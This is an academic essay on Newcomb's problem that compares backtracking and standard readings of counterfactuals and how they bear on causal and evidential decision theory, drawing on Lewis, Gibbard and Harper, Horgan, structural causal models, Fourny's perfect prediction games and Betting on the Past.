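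The same priorities apply to the million you found. In one world where you take both boxes, history matches ours until a few of your neurons fire differently just before you choose. In another, the neurons fire differently the day before, you become a two-boxer, and the predictor notices and leaves the box empty. Each world needs only a small violation of the laws of nature, but the first matches ours for a day longer, so it is closer, and in it the million is still in the box. The predictor has made its first mistake in that world, but its perfect record is only an approximate similarity between the worlds, so losing it counts for little or nothing.

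### When backtracking is correct

Lewis described the backtracking reading and then set it aside. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, thought a good theory should cover both directions in time at once. It seems natural to say that if Adlai Stevenson had been President in 1953, he would have won the 1952 election and the Vietnam War would not have escalated in the 1960s. On Lewis's account, a speaker who says this has to change standards halfway through the sentence.

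Bennett also questioned why the closest worlds should contain any violations of the laws. If they contain none, the signal can't vanish from Nixon's wire, and Fine's problem goes away without giving perfect match any special weight. But if the world is deterministic, a different choice then requires a different past, all the way back. Whether you would have found the opaque box empty depends on whether the differences would have shown up in what the predictor examined. A detailed brain scan would probably have shown them, but a record of your birthplace might not have.

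Lewis had already answered this proposal with a remark from an earlier paper of Bennett's own. If a small change today meant changes throughout history, we would know far too little to tell which counterfactuals were true. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base decisions on counterfactuals.

Khoo, in *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited*, asks what makes people hear one reading or the other. He adapts a story in which you see your friend Smith on the edge of a high roof above bare concrete. Smith steps back, and you say with relief that if he had jumped, he would have died. Beth disagrees. She argues that Smith is rational and wants to live, so he would have jumped only if there had been a net, and would then have lived. Khoo finds that Beth has a good case, but that it doesn't show your relief was misplaced. He takes this as a sign that the standard reading is the default.

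People usually switch to the other reading after somebody mentions what would have been different earlier, as Beth did with the net. Khoo cites an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues that confirms this. Participants learned that event A had caused B and C, either of which was enough to cause D, and that all four had occurred. The experimenters asked whether D would have occurred if B had not. The answer is yes if A is held fixed, because C would still have caused D, and no if the absence of B means that A was absent too. On a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), the average answer was 0.5 among people who heard this question first and 0 among those who had first considered whether A would have occurred. The earlier question made people less sure of the standard answer but didn't lead them to the opposite one.

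On Khoo's theory, a counterfactual concerns the ways history could have gone from some past time onwards, and the conversation determines the time and which facts to take for granted. He argues that putting Lewis's fourth priority above his third isn't enough to get the backtracking reading, because all of history could then change, and in some of the resulting worlds Smith grew up depressed and there is no net. Beth wants only enough backtracking for there to be a net, just as a one-boxer wants only enough for the prediction to be different.

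If the relevant time is this morning, after the predictor has filled the box, you would still have found the million had you taken both boxes. If it is last week, and everyone takes the predictor's skill for granted, you would have found the box empty. Most tellings of Newcomb's problem emphasize the predictor's skill, which may make the second reading come to mind unusually easily. Relief doesn't help us choose between the readings here. A two-boxer would expect you to regret leaving the thousand dollars, but a one-boxer who has just found a million may feel very relieved that she didn't take both boxes.

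Both readings are therefore legitimate and intelligible. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formally defines the second for causal models, as an addition to the standard kind of counterfactual. The remaining question is which reading a chooser should use.

### Causal decision theory and its counterfactuals

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, start from the thought that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. They developed an idea of the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's into one of the first versions of CDT:

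U(a) = Σ P(if I did a, o would result) × u(o)

Here the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and u(o) is the value of each.

To apply the formula to Newcomb's problem, Gibbard and Harper define causal independence. A state is causally independent of your choice between two acts if it would obtain under one act exactly when it would obtain under the other. They treat the presence of the million as causally independent of your choice, because the predictor has already either filled the box or left it empty. The probability that the million would be there is then the same for both acts, so CDT gives its usual result that taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

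Gibbard and Harper's formula recommends one-boxing if its counterfactuals are given the backtracking reading. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that the prediction is right and that it would still have been right if you had chosen differently. The probability that you would find the million is then 0.99 if you took one box and 0.01 if you took both. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as on EDT. Gibbard and Harper's formula recommends two-boxing only because they read its counterfactuals in the standard way.

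Gibbard and Harper keep to that reading even for a predictor they call infallible, meaning one that is in fact always right. Before you choose, you might say both "If I took one box, I would get a million" and "If I took both, I would get a thousand". Gibbard and Harper have to say that the sentence about the act you won't perform is false. In *Two-boxing is irrational*, Harold Noonan doubts that English works this way. Someone who hasn't made up her mind, he argues, has every reason to assert both sentences, and it would be bizarre for her to say "If I took one box, I would get nothing". But he allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate what their conditionals mean.

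Other causal decision theorists did that. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* finds that all the theory's founders relied on counterfactuals or accepted a version of the theory that did. Lewis used ordinary English counterfactuals on their standard reading. Brian Skyrms distrusted ordinary conditionals because they are ambiguous, so he used regimented ones that hold fixed whatever the chooser can't influence. A causal decision theorist who follows Skyrms doesn't need to show that English conditionals always work this way.

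Gallow also explains why later versions are more complicated than Gibbard and Harper's. Suppose a ticket costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose money either way, but if there is no fact about how the coin would land, neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true. Both sentences then have probability zero, and the formula values the bet at zero, the same as refusing it. Lewis and Skyrms therefore asked what the chances of each outcome would be. The change makes no difference to Newcomb's problem, because the money is either there or not.

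### Horgan's argument for backtracking

In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, Horgan (1981) argues that the backtracking reading should guide the choice. He accepts that what is in the opaque box doesn't causally depend on what you do. But if you are completely certain that the prediction is right, then your act, together with something you are certain of, logically implies what is in the box. Horgan considers this kind of dependence at least as important as causal independence, and he thinks it takes precedence when you are certain.

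On his resolution, you hold fixed that the predictor is right and let the contents of the box vary. The reason to prefer it is that you know you won't leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing. You will either take one box and get a million or take both and get a thousand. On the standard reading, you compare one of these results with something you are sure will not happen.

Schwarz raised a similar question about a different game. He asked whether you can justify a move by its good chance of leading to some outcome when you are certain that the outcome will never occur. He suggested that perhaps you should consider only the closest worlds that might be actual for all you know.

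As it stands, this principle seems to rule out too much. You are certain you won't step in front of the next bus, and therefore that it won't hit you today. You still have to consider being hit, because that is your reason for staying on the pavement. Horgan's answer depends on what he calls act-independent knowledge, which doesn't rest on evidence about which act you will perform. You know the bus won't hit you only because you know you won't step out. But you can know that the prediction matches your choice without knowing what you will choose, just as you can know that a photocopy matches the original without reading either.

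A two-boxer can accept all this and still deny that it settles what to do. Knowing that a photocopy matches its original doesn't tell you whether it would still have matched if someone had altered the original after copying it. She agrees that she won't leave with $1,001,000 if the predictor is right, but thinks that if the million is there, she can get the extra thousand just by taking it.

Horgan sets out the deadlock with two arguments about power. A one-boxer reasons that, since the prediction is certainly right, she has no power to make it wrong. She can get $1,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one, so taking one is better. A two-boxer reasons that she has the power to get either $1,001,000 or $1,000,000 if the million is there, and either $1,000 or nothing if it isn't, so taking both is better in each case. The word "power" has the same two readings as the counterfactuals,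 so using it brings the two sides no closer to agreement.

By 1985 Horgan had come to see the dispute as a stalemate. A one-boxer can defend the backtracking reading by saying that a chooser should disregard outcomes she knows will not occur whatever she does. A two-boxer can defend the standard reading by saying that a chooser should hold fixed whatever she can't influence. Each relies on a policy that the other rejects. Horgan still favoured one box, but he couldn't show that everyone was rationally required to ignore outcomes in which the prediction is wrong. He eventually called the problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which two principles of rationality conflict.

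### Accepting that you would have found the box empty

Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, describes the usual view that a two-boxer can't agree with Horgan about what would have happened. If the prediction would have been different had you chosen differently, one-boxing seems rational, and if it would have been the same, the dominance argument seems to succeed. The philosopher John Martin Fischer claimed instead that a two-boxer can grant the backtracking counterfactuals and still rely on dominance. Carlson calls Fischer's argument ingenious but thinks it fails.

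Anyone in Fischer's position faces an obvious difficulty. According to the dominance argument, you would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. But if you would get $1,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking one, then taking both would get you $999,000 less. Nobody can accept both claims on a single reading of "would". A two-boxer can accept each on a different reading, as Lewis did with Jim and Jack, but she then has to explain why only the standard reading should guide her choice.

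Suppose that Jim drank too much last night and can't remember whether he and Jack quarrelled. He cares far more about the friendship than about any help he might get today. He knows how proud he is, so he accepts that if he asked Jack for help, there would have to have been no quarrel. It would still be silly of him to ask for help *in order to* make last night peaceful, because asking now can't change whether they quarrelled. Jim can accept the backtracking counterfactual but give it no weight in his decision, so Fischer's conclusion seems right in this case, whatever is wrong with his argument for it.

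A defender of EDT would say that Jim can already feel how reluctant he is to ask, so asking gives him no further evidence about last night. This is the tickle defence again, and it explains why he needn't ask. But if he felt nothing unusual and asking were good evidence of a peaceful evening, asking still wouldn't help the friendship.

### Whether getting more than you would have is a reason

Noonan grants the two-boxer the standard counterfactual for the sake of argument, but argues that it can't justify taking both boxes. His main premise is that an aim one can state only with a counterfactual, such as "to get more than I would if I took one box", justifies an act only if it leads to another aim that the act achieves and that one can state without a counterfactual.

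He illustrates this with a businessman who is obsessed with doing better than his rival would have done in his place. The businessman can make $900,000 easily, $2 million by honest effort, or $3 million dishonestly. He thinks his rival would have made $1 million. His obsession therefore commits him to making more than $1 million, which rules out the $900,000, but it gives him no reason to prefer $3 million to $2 million.

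Suppose someone has decided to take both boxes and expects the opaque one to be empty. She thinks that if she took one box, she would get nothing. She wants to do better than that, so she aims to get more than nothing. But she already believed that if she *does* take one box, she will get a million, and her decision gives her no reason to stop believing this. One-boxing would therefore achieve that aim too. Noonan concludes that she has no reason for two-boxing that isn't an equally good reason for one-boxing. A one-boxer, by contrast, can say that her aim is to get a million.

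The argument depends on both prizes being money. Noonan contrasts Newcomb's problem with a story of David Hume's, in which a farmer refuses to help his neighbour with the harvest because he is sure that the neighbour won't help him in return. Noonan finds this refusal intelligible because the farmer's aim is to spend the day in leisure. If the visible box held a voucher for a day's holiday, which the chooser valued exactly as much as a thousand dollars, she would achieve the simple aim of having the holiday by taking both boxes, but not by taking only the opaque box.

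Noonan could reply that a day's holiday is a poor reason to give up a million. But that reply compares the two aims, and the comparison depends on whether the chooser should use the probability of the million given her act or hold that probability fixed, which is what EDT and CDT disagree about. It would also be strange if two-boxing made sense when the small prize was a holiday but not when it was the money to pay for one.

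A theory of conditionals probably won't settle the choice. If a language had a separate verb form for each reading, a chooser who spoke it could state every entry in the table of winnings unambiguously, and she would still have to decide how many boxes to take. Khoo's evidence that people hear the standard reading first shows something about what they usually care about, but a one-boxer can reply that Newcomb's problem is unusual. The better argument for the standard reading is that a chooser can't change what a predictor did yesterday after scanning her brain, just as Jim can't change what happened last night. That is a claim about what should count as a reason, and it would be just as plausible or implausible in a language without counterfactuals.

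### A perfect record and the inability to err

A predictor that has never erred may have been lucky. If 1,024 people each tossed a coin to predict the choices of ten others, you would expect one of them to be right every time, though that person could easily have erred. Even a record too long to be explained by luck contains only what each person chose and what she found in the opaque box, not what she would have found if she had chosen differently.

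*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) defines a perfect predictor as one that is right about the player's actual choice and would also have been right if she had made the other one. The second condition goes beyond a good record and amounts to the backtracking counterfactual. Anyone who stipulates it has therefore already assumed that a one-boxer would have found the opaque box empty if she had taken both boxes.

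Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, tries to derive something similar from accuracy alone. He argues that a reliable predictor must be right in the vast majority of nearby possible worlds. If you believed it was wrong in a large share of them, you couldn't be confident in its prediction, because for all you know you are in one of the worlds where it is wrong. To simplify the calculation, Dorst supposes that the predictor is right in all nearby worlds. In the closest world in which you take both boxes, it then expects this and leaves the opaque box empty. By Gibbard and Harper's formula, one-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so their version of CDT recommends taking one box.

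But a predictor that is right in most nearby worlds, rather than all of them, can still be wrong in the one that determines what it would have predicted had you chosen otherwise. Suppose there are 1,000 nearby worlds, all equally likely as far as you know. You take one box in 500 of them and both in the other 500, and the predictor is wrong in five of each. You can then be 99 per cent sure that it is right. Suppose also that you in fact take one box and find the million. On Lewis's ranking, the closest world in which you take both matches ours until after the predictor has filled the box. The million is therefore there in that world too, which makes it one of the five in which you take both and the predictor is wrong.

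Dorst also objects to Gibbard and Harper's definition of causal independence, and this objection succeeds. Suppose that today is your only chance to visit the zoo. If you go, it was true a year ago that you were a year away from going, and if you don't, it wasn't. On their definition, that fact about last year causally depends on what you do today, which is absurd. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not always causal. But you could go or stay at home without any object having been in a different place last year. Whether a box contains a million dollars does depend on where objects are, so the example gives no reason to think that the money would have been absent if you had taken both boxes.

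An argument that a predictor could not err may also rely on an ambiguity in "could not". Leslie imagines a universe in two halves, with you in one and your double in the other. If you throw a stone, your double couldn't fail to throw one too, "granted that he really was my double". Leslie says you "quasi-cause" his throw. This isn't true causation, but he thinks it is just as useful, so if you want a bird killed in the other half, you need only throw a stone in yours.

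No one can be your exact double and act differently from you. It doesn't follow that if you had thrown a stone, your double would have thrown one too, because he might instead have stopped being your exact double. Similarly, a correct prediction must match your choice, but so must a lucky guess. The match doesn't show that the prediction would have been correct if you had chosen differently.

The standard reading gives the second answer, that the prediction would have been different, only if there is no possible world in which the predictor is wrong about you. Lewis's ranking would then have to pick a world in which you take both boxes and the opaque one is empty, even though that requires a different past. A guarantee from the laws of nature wouldn't be enough, because Lewis allows the closest world to contain a small violation of those laws, and a few neurons firing differently after the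 prediction could be one.

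## A predictor that would be right whatever you chose

Suppose a predictor would have been right about you whichever act you chose. Its prediction then differs between the world where you take one box and the world where you take both, even though your choice comes too late to influence it. Structural causal models let us calculate what such a predictor would have done. Such a model consists of background conditions, which it leaves unexplained, and laws that determine everything else from those conditions.

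A model of Newcomb's problem needs only three background conditions. One is the chooser's disposition: half of all people are disposed to take one box and half to take both. Another is whether she slips, meaning that she acts against her disposition, which happens with probability 0.05. The last is whether the predictor, who scans her disposition the day before, misreads it, which also happens with probability 0.05. A slip need not be a mistake. If she thinks of a good argument after the scan and it changes her choice, that counts as a slip too. The laws are:

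choice = her disposition (the opposite if she slips)

prediction = her disposition (the opposite if the predictor misreads it)

winnings = $1,000,000 if the prediction is one-boxing, plus $1,000 if she takes both boxes

The prediction matches the choice if neither error occurs or if both do, so the probability of a match is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

This is the predictor's accuracy for each act. On EDT, one-boxing is therefore worth $905,000 and two-boxing $96,000.

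### Changing only the choice

You take one box and find the million. To work out what would have happened if you had taken both, most users of these models follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method. You first infer the background conditions from what happened. Here, there is a 99.7 per cent chance that neither error occurred, and a 0.3 per cent chance that you are a two-boxer who slipped and took one box, and whom the predictor misread. You then replace the law for the choice with one that makes you take both boxes, and recalculate, as in Sjölander's models.

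The choice isn't an input to the law for the prediction, so the prediction is still one-boxing and you would have left with $1,001,000. This interventional counterfactual agrees with Lewis's standard reading, except that Pearl deletes a law where Lewis allows a small violation of the laws of nature.

Sjölander applies the same method to a fuller model, which also includes each person's beliefs and the decision theory she follows. This model has no arrow from the act to the prediction, so CDT recommends taking both boxes, as usual. Sjölander's own theory, called personal decision theory, also recommends both. On this theory, you maximize what you would get under an intervention rather than the average for people in your population.

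Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should want everyone to follow. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT on this test if people's beliefs are correct and their decision theory affects their winnings only through the act it recommends. The second condition can fail in Newcomb's problem. A predictor might study people's eye movements, body language or brain activity, and their decision theory might affect all of these. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-boxing prediction would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. Everyone would then gain the small prize, x, for certain but lose the large one, z, more often, so the average change would be

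x − zΔ

CDT does better only if Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If disposition in the three-condition model stands for decision theory, Δ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. People disposed to take one box would win $950,050 on average, and people disposed to take both would win $50,950.

A policy-maker who can reach people before the scan should therefore teach them to take one box. Like Burgess's advice to commit early, this doesn't help anyone the predictor has already scanned.

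Sjölander also considers theories that tell people to randomize. Let p be the probability of taking both boxes and q(p) the resulting probability that the predictor expects this. He says the best theory between the two extremes satisfies q′(p) = x/z. With Neal's three simulations, the policy he found, which takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times, meets this condition. Taking one box about once in 6,000 times also meets it, even though no other policy does worse, so the condition alone doesn't identify the best theory.

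### Keeping the laws and changing the past

In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, Julius von Kügelgen, Abdirisak Mohamed and Sander Beckers reverse Pearl's approach by keeping every law and letting the background conditions differ. If you had taken both boxes, then either your disposition would have been different or you would have slipped. The laws don't determine which, so the method also needs a probability distribution over the background conditions of the other world, given those of the actual one. You combine this distribution with what actually happened, discard every world in which you don't take both boxes, and see what the predictor expected in the worlds that remain.

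The modeller has to choose the distribution. One option *Backtracking Counterfactuals* mentions is to ignore what actually happened and redraw all the background conditions from their original probabilities. The chance that the predictor would have expected two-boxing is then the same as its chance among people who take both boxes, 0.905, which is also the figure EDT uses.

Another option is to let only some of the conditions change. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (de Aguas and Jullum, 2026) develops this idea and uses the word "scope" for the set of conditions that may change. If the scope contains only the slip, your disposition stays as it was, so you would have taken both boxes by slipping, and the predictor would still have expected one box. If the scope contains only the disposition, you would have been a two-boxer and the predictor would have noticed. The table gives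 the results for someone who took one box and found the million.

| What may differ in the other world | Chance that the predictor would have expected two-boxing | Average winnings with both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The choice alone, by intervention | 0 | $1,001,000 |
| Only whether you slip | 0 | $1,001,000 |
| Only your disposition | 1 | $1,000 |
| Everything, redrawn at random | 0.905 | $96,000 |
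| Only whether the predictor misreads you | No answer | No answer |

The last row has no answer because a misreading can't change what you choose. The second row has the same answer as the first, so a person can hold all the laws of nature fixed, backtrack, and still conclude that taking both boxes would have brought $1,000 more. Backtracking favours one box only if it traces the different choice to a different disposition.

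It doesn't have to do so with much confidence. Let t be the chance that the different choice would have come from a different disposition and not from a slip, and suppose the predictor would have read the disposition correctly either way. With both boxes you would have won, on average,

1,001,000 − 1,000,000t

If t is above 0.001, this is less than the million you found. So someone who backtracks can favour two boxes only if she is almost sure that a different choice would have been a slip.

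A preference for small changes need not make a slip more likely. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* describes a rule, devised by the psychologists Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp, under which each background condition keeps its actual value with probability s and is otherwise redrawn. When s is close to 1, the other world is nearly always the same as ours, and the choice rarely differs. Yet in this example, the chance that the predictor would have expected two-boxing is exactly 0.905 for every s below 1. Redrawing produces a two-boxing disposition half the time but a slip only one time in 20, so most of the different choices still come from a different disposition.

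Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, propose instead to pick the background conditions that are closest to the actual ones by some measure of distance. In their example, a single stop signal controls two production lines and both have stopped. Only the signal can differ, so if the first line had kept running, the signal would have been off and the second line would have kept running too. In Newcomb's problem, either a different disposition or a slip is possible, and if each counts as one unit of change, they tie. If a change of disposition counts for more than a slip, the slip is closer and the million stays in the box, but if it counts for less, the box is empty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a modelling choice and doesn't follow from keeping the laws.

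Historians face a similar choice when they ask how things might have gone. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* gives the example of a rifleman in a firing squad who might not have fired. A historian could suppose that he disobeyed or that the court never ordered the execution, depending on which would have been the smaller departure from what happened. Knowing about the rifleman and the court helps the historian decide. We could similarly use what we know about people to work out how often those who take both boxes were disposed to do so all along. In the model, 95 per cent of them were. But two-boxers never disputed that taking both boxes indicates such a disposition.

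*Backtracking Counterfactuals* also proves that models with different laws imply the same backtracking counterfactuals if they allow the same combinations of values. This is a problem for anyone who wants to base a decision on such counterfactuals. Suppose nobody ever slips or misreads. Choices and predictions could then match because a cheat copies your choice, because a hypnotist makes you do what he predicted, or because a scan detects your disposition. In all three cases, the prediction would have been different if you had chosen differently. CDT recommends one box with the cheat and two with the scan, but a chooser can't use backtracking counterfactuals to work out which of them she faces. A one-boxer can reply that she doesn't need to know, because she would take one box in either case. Von Kügelgen and his co-authors recommend backtracking for diagnosing how something came about and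 interventions for working out what an action would achieve.

### Two kinds of free choice

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy based a theory of games on predictions that would have been right whatever the players did. Fourny (2019) traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Dupuy. In the causal model, assuming such predictions means ruling out slips and misreadings, so only the disposition can vary.

In *Contingent Free Choice*, the computer scientist Ghislain Fourny distinguishes two meanings of free choice to answer the objection that people aren't free if others can always foresee what they do. If your choice is *independently* free, it is uncorrelated with everything it couldn't have caused, and all of those things would have been the same had you chosen differently. If it is only *contingently* free, you could have acted otherwise in the sense that, for each act you are considering, there is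 a possible world where you perform it, though that world may have a different past.

Fourny states the difference with a function f that takes a world and an act and returns the closest world in which you perform that act. Write a world as a pair, with the act first and the prediction second. Suppose you take one box, as predicted. For independent free choice,

f((one, one), both) = (both, one)

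and you would have left with $1,001,000. Contingent free choice doesn't determine the result by itself, but it allows one to add that the prediction is right in every possible world. Then

f((one, one), both) = (both, both)

and you would have left with $1,000. Fourny considers his approach a kind of CDT, since it compares what would happen under each act. It gives the same advice as Gibbard and Harper's formula does on the backtracking reading. He thinks one-boxers and two-boxers are equally rational and simply make different assumptions about freedom.

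This is too simple. Independent free choice rules out any correlation between choice and prediction, but two-boxers can accept the correlation, as Neal pointed out against Wolpert and Benford. Fourny argues that a choice uncorrelated with the past would also leave the past unchanged in the closest worlds. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that a choice correlated with the past would change it. In the causal model, the choice and the prediction match 90.5 per cent of the time, yet intervening on the choice doesn't change the prediction.

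Fourny also appeals to quantum physics. When two physicists measure a pair of entangled particles along the same axis, they get matching results however far apart they are. He says that if one of them had got the opposite result, the other would have too, although no signal could have passed between them. This may be a good example of counterfactual dependence without causation. However, a physicist chooses only the axis, not the result, and her choice of axis doesn't change the other physicist's chance of getting either result. The example therefore doesn't show a distant event depending on what somebody chooses.

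Fourny has to explain why you don't influence the past even though it would have been different had you chosen differently. Lewis defined causation in terms of counterfactuals but excluded the backtracking ones. Fourny instead uses physics to limit what can cause what, so that an event can have effects only where a signal from it could arrive. Some such restriction is necessary to keep your choice today from counting as a cause of yesterday's prediction. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) offers a definition of causation that works with any account of counterfactuals, including those that allow backtracking. Roughly, A causes B if both happen and there is some fact such that, had A not happened and that fact still held, B would not have happened. If the predictor would have been right whatever you did, your choice is a cause of the prediction under this definition.

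### The baker's problem

Dupuy's theory is meant for games in which people foresee each other's moves. Fourny illustrates it with a baker, Peter, who can keep a loaf of bread or give it to a customer, Mary. If he gives it to her, she can pay or walk away.

| What happens | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter keeps the bread | 0 | 0 |
| Peter gives it and Mary pays | 1 | 1 |
| Peter gives it and Mary walks away | −1 | 2 |

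Game theorists usually solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last move. Once Mary has the bread, she gets 2 by walking away and 1 by paying, so she would walk away. Peter knows this and keeps the bread. Both get 0, although both would have preferred an honest sale.

Dupuy assumes that in every possible world the players are rational and foresee the outcome correctly. He conjectured that exactly one outcome of a game is then possible, and that no other outcome would be better for everybody. Fourny, Stéphane Reiche and Dupuy proved this in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* for games with finitely many moves in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves, chance plays no part, and no player is indifferent between two outcomes.

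They cross off outcomes that could not happen if everyone foresaw them. Suppose everyone foresaw that Peter would give Mary the bread and she would walk away. Peter would get −1, so he would keep the bread and get 0 instead, and the foreseen outcome would not happen. The players can therefore rule it out. The forecast would prevent itself from coming true, much as the time traveller in the paradox prevents his own birth. In the two remaining outcomes, Peter gets 0 if he keeps the bread and 1 if he gives it to Mary and she pays. He therefore gives it to her, and she pays because that is the only outcome left. If everyone foresees this, nobody departs from it, and the forecast comes true.

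The same reasoning changes the result of longer games. In one, a referee adds a dollar to a pot before each turn, up to five dollars, and Peter and Mary take turns to grab the pot or leave it. The player who doesn't get the pot receives a little more the longer the game lasts. By backward induction, Peter grabs the first dollar. But in the theory of perfect prediction, Mary can't grab the pot at her first turn, because Peter would get nothing, and he would have foreseen that and taken his dollar. She can't grab it at her second turn either, because Peter would get only 2 dollars when he could have taken 3 the turn before. The game therefore runs to the end, and Peter takes 5 dollars.

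The proof that exactly one outcome survives is fairly simple. The outcome that the player to move likes best can never be ruled out at that stage, because he would do nothing to avoid it. Outcomes also can't survive on two different branches. If they did, the one he likes least would be worse for him than everything left on the other branch, so if he foresaw it, he would take the other branch, which rules it out. That leaves the players with one branch, and they repeat the argument at the next move until they reach a single outcome.

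A similar argument shows that no other outcome would be better for everyone. If one were, the players must have ruled it out at some stage because the person to move could be sure of doing better. The surviving outcome is even worse for that person, so the players would have ruled it out too. However, *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* notes that in some games one of the players does worse than under backward induction.

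Fourny (2017) extends the idea to players who move without seeing each other's choices, so the prediction happens in another room rather than in the past. The players repeatedly cross off every outcome that gives somebody less than she could guarantee herself. In Lewis's Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner can guarantee herself $1,000 by taking it, which rules out the two outcomes in which one of them gets nothing. In the two that remain, both leave the money or both take it. Leaving it now guarantees a million, so both leave it. In games of this type, the method may rule out every outcome. If one survives, it is the only one, and no other outcome would be better for everybody.

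### What Mary gains by paying

The obvious objection is that Mary has no reason to pay once she has the bread. She would rather have 2 than 1, Peter can't take the loaf back, and he already made his prediction this morning. Fourny answers that if she walked away, Peter would have known and she would never have had the bread. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* says that she forbids herself to walk away because her own reasoning has shown it to be impossible. For readers who find that too strong, Fourny suggests that Mary pays out of principle, in the manner of Immanuel Kant. But then she gives up something she wants for the sake of a principle, whereas the theory was meant to show that she pays because it is in her interest.

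The argument from impossibility also conflicts with Fourny's definition of freedom. A contingently free choice requires a possible world for each act the chooser is considering. Mary can walk away with the bread only in a world where Peter has given it to her, and if he is rational and foresees everything in every world, he never gives it to someone who will walk away. So she walks away with the bread in no possible world, and by Fourny's definition she isn't free to do it. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because the chooser stands in front of the boxes whatever the predictor expected, and each act has a world in which the prediction is right.

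Peter could foresee Mary's plan, and she can plan not to pay even if she never gets the bread. Suppose he foresees her plan correctly with probability r and gives her the loaf if he expects payment. A plan to pay is then worth r to her on average, and a plan to walk away is worth 2(1 − r). Planning to pay is better if r is above two-thirds, so the benefit doesn't depend on perfect foresight. But the benefit comes from having the plan before Peter decides. Once Mary has the bread, paying costs her 1, however good his foresight was.

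*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* offers a different defence, that the players only have to believe in perfect prediction. If Peter and Mary both believe in it, he gives her the bread, she pays, and each gets 1. That is true, but people can do well by sharing a false belief, and Mary would do better still if she lost hers just after she got the bread. The paper also suggests that two-boxers could use the theory to find terms for a contract. A causal decision theorist would welcome that, because if Mary signs a contract with a penalty of more than 1 for not paying, she no longer does better by walking away, and Peter can trust her without foreseeing anything.

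## A prediction fixed by the past and the laws of nature

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the state of the universe yesterday determines what you do today. Some fact about yesterday then matches your choice as a correct prediction would, even though nobody has scanned your brain or written anything down. Ahmed's decision problem Betting on the Past uses such a fact. You must take one of two bets, and Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives them the payoffs below. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that you will take the second bet.

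| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Second bet | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

The first bet pays $9 more than the second whether or not P is true. But if you take the first, yesterday's state can't have guaranteed that you would take the second, so P is false and you lose a dollar. If you take the second and determinism is true, P is true and you win a dollar, so nobody in a deterministic world wins or loses the $10.

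If you are certain of determinism, EDT values the first bet at −$1 and the second at $1. On CDT, you can't influence yesterday, so you use the same probability p for P in both rows:

U(first bet) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(second bet) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

CDT therefore recommends the first bet, which you know will lose, because taking it is like betting that you aren't taking it. Kment, who rejects EDT as a general theory, agrees with Ahmed that you should take the second.

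You needn't be certain of determinism to prefer the second bet on EDT. If determinism is false, P is false too, and the second bet loses $10. If your probability for determinism is d whichever bet you take, the second bet is worth 11d − 10 dollars on EDT. That is more than the first bet's value of −1 if d is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent.

If you add $10 to every payoff, you get Newcomb's problem with $9 in the visible box and $11 or nothing in the opaque one. Taking the first bet corresponds to two-boxing, and P corresponds to a prediction of one-boxing. A two-boxer who wants to take the second bet therefore has to explain how P differs from a prediction.

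The philosopher James Joyce defends CDT by denying that you have a real choice if determinism is true, since one of the two acts is then impossible for you. He says you should consider only the case where determinism is false, in which the first bet is better. Kment replies with a choice between two options that depend on determinism. One pays $1 million if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The other loses $1 million if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, you should choose the option that could pay $1, even if you are nearly certain that determinism is true. That is hard to accept, and in any case the past might determine what you do by determining how you deliberate.

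### Broken laws or a different past

CDT went wrong in Betting on the Past by supposing that yesterday would have been the same whichever bet you took. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, explains why that supposition is hard to give up. Suppose that determinism is true and you didn't blink a moment ago. It seems that if you had blinked, the distant past would have been the same, and also that the laws of nature would still have held. But the distant past and the laws together entail that you didn't blink, so these two claims imply that if you had blinked, you wouldn't have.

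Lewis gives up the claim about the laws, because his similarity ranking allows a small violation of them just before you blink. Dorr, like Bennett, gives up the claim about the past, but thinks the universe need only have differed very slightly all the way back, in ways nobody could have noticed.

Lewis objected that small differences soon grow into large ones. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories, two histories stay as close as you like for as long as you like if they start close enough together. If differences grew tenfold every day, for example, two histories that differed only in the fortieth decimal place would still agree to about ten places a month later. This continuity alone doesn't guarantee that one of these histories ends with a blink, but it does answer Lewis's objection. Since most predictors couldn't detect such tiny differences, Dorr's reading also changes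 little about them.

Dorr's main argument against Lewis's reading concerns Frank, a scientist who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's reading, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and his whole career devoted to a mistake. Suppose Frank cares about this more than anything else, and that he foolishly buys ten lottery tickets whenever he leaves the house. If he expects to buy them again, then according to CDT he should, because if he didn't, his career would have been devoted to a mistake. By the same reasoning, he need not regret any past blunder, since if he had avoided it, his career would also have been devoted to a mistake.

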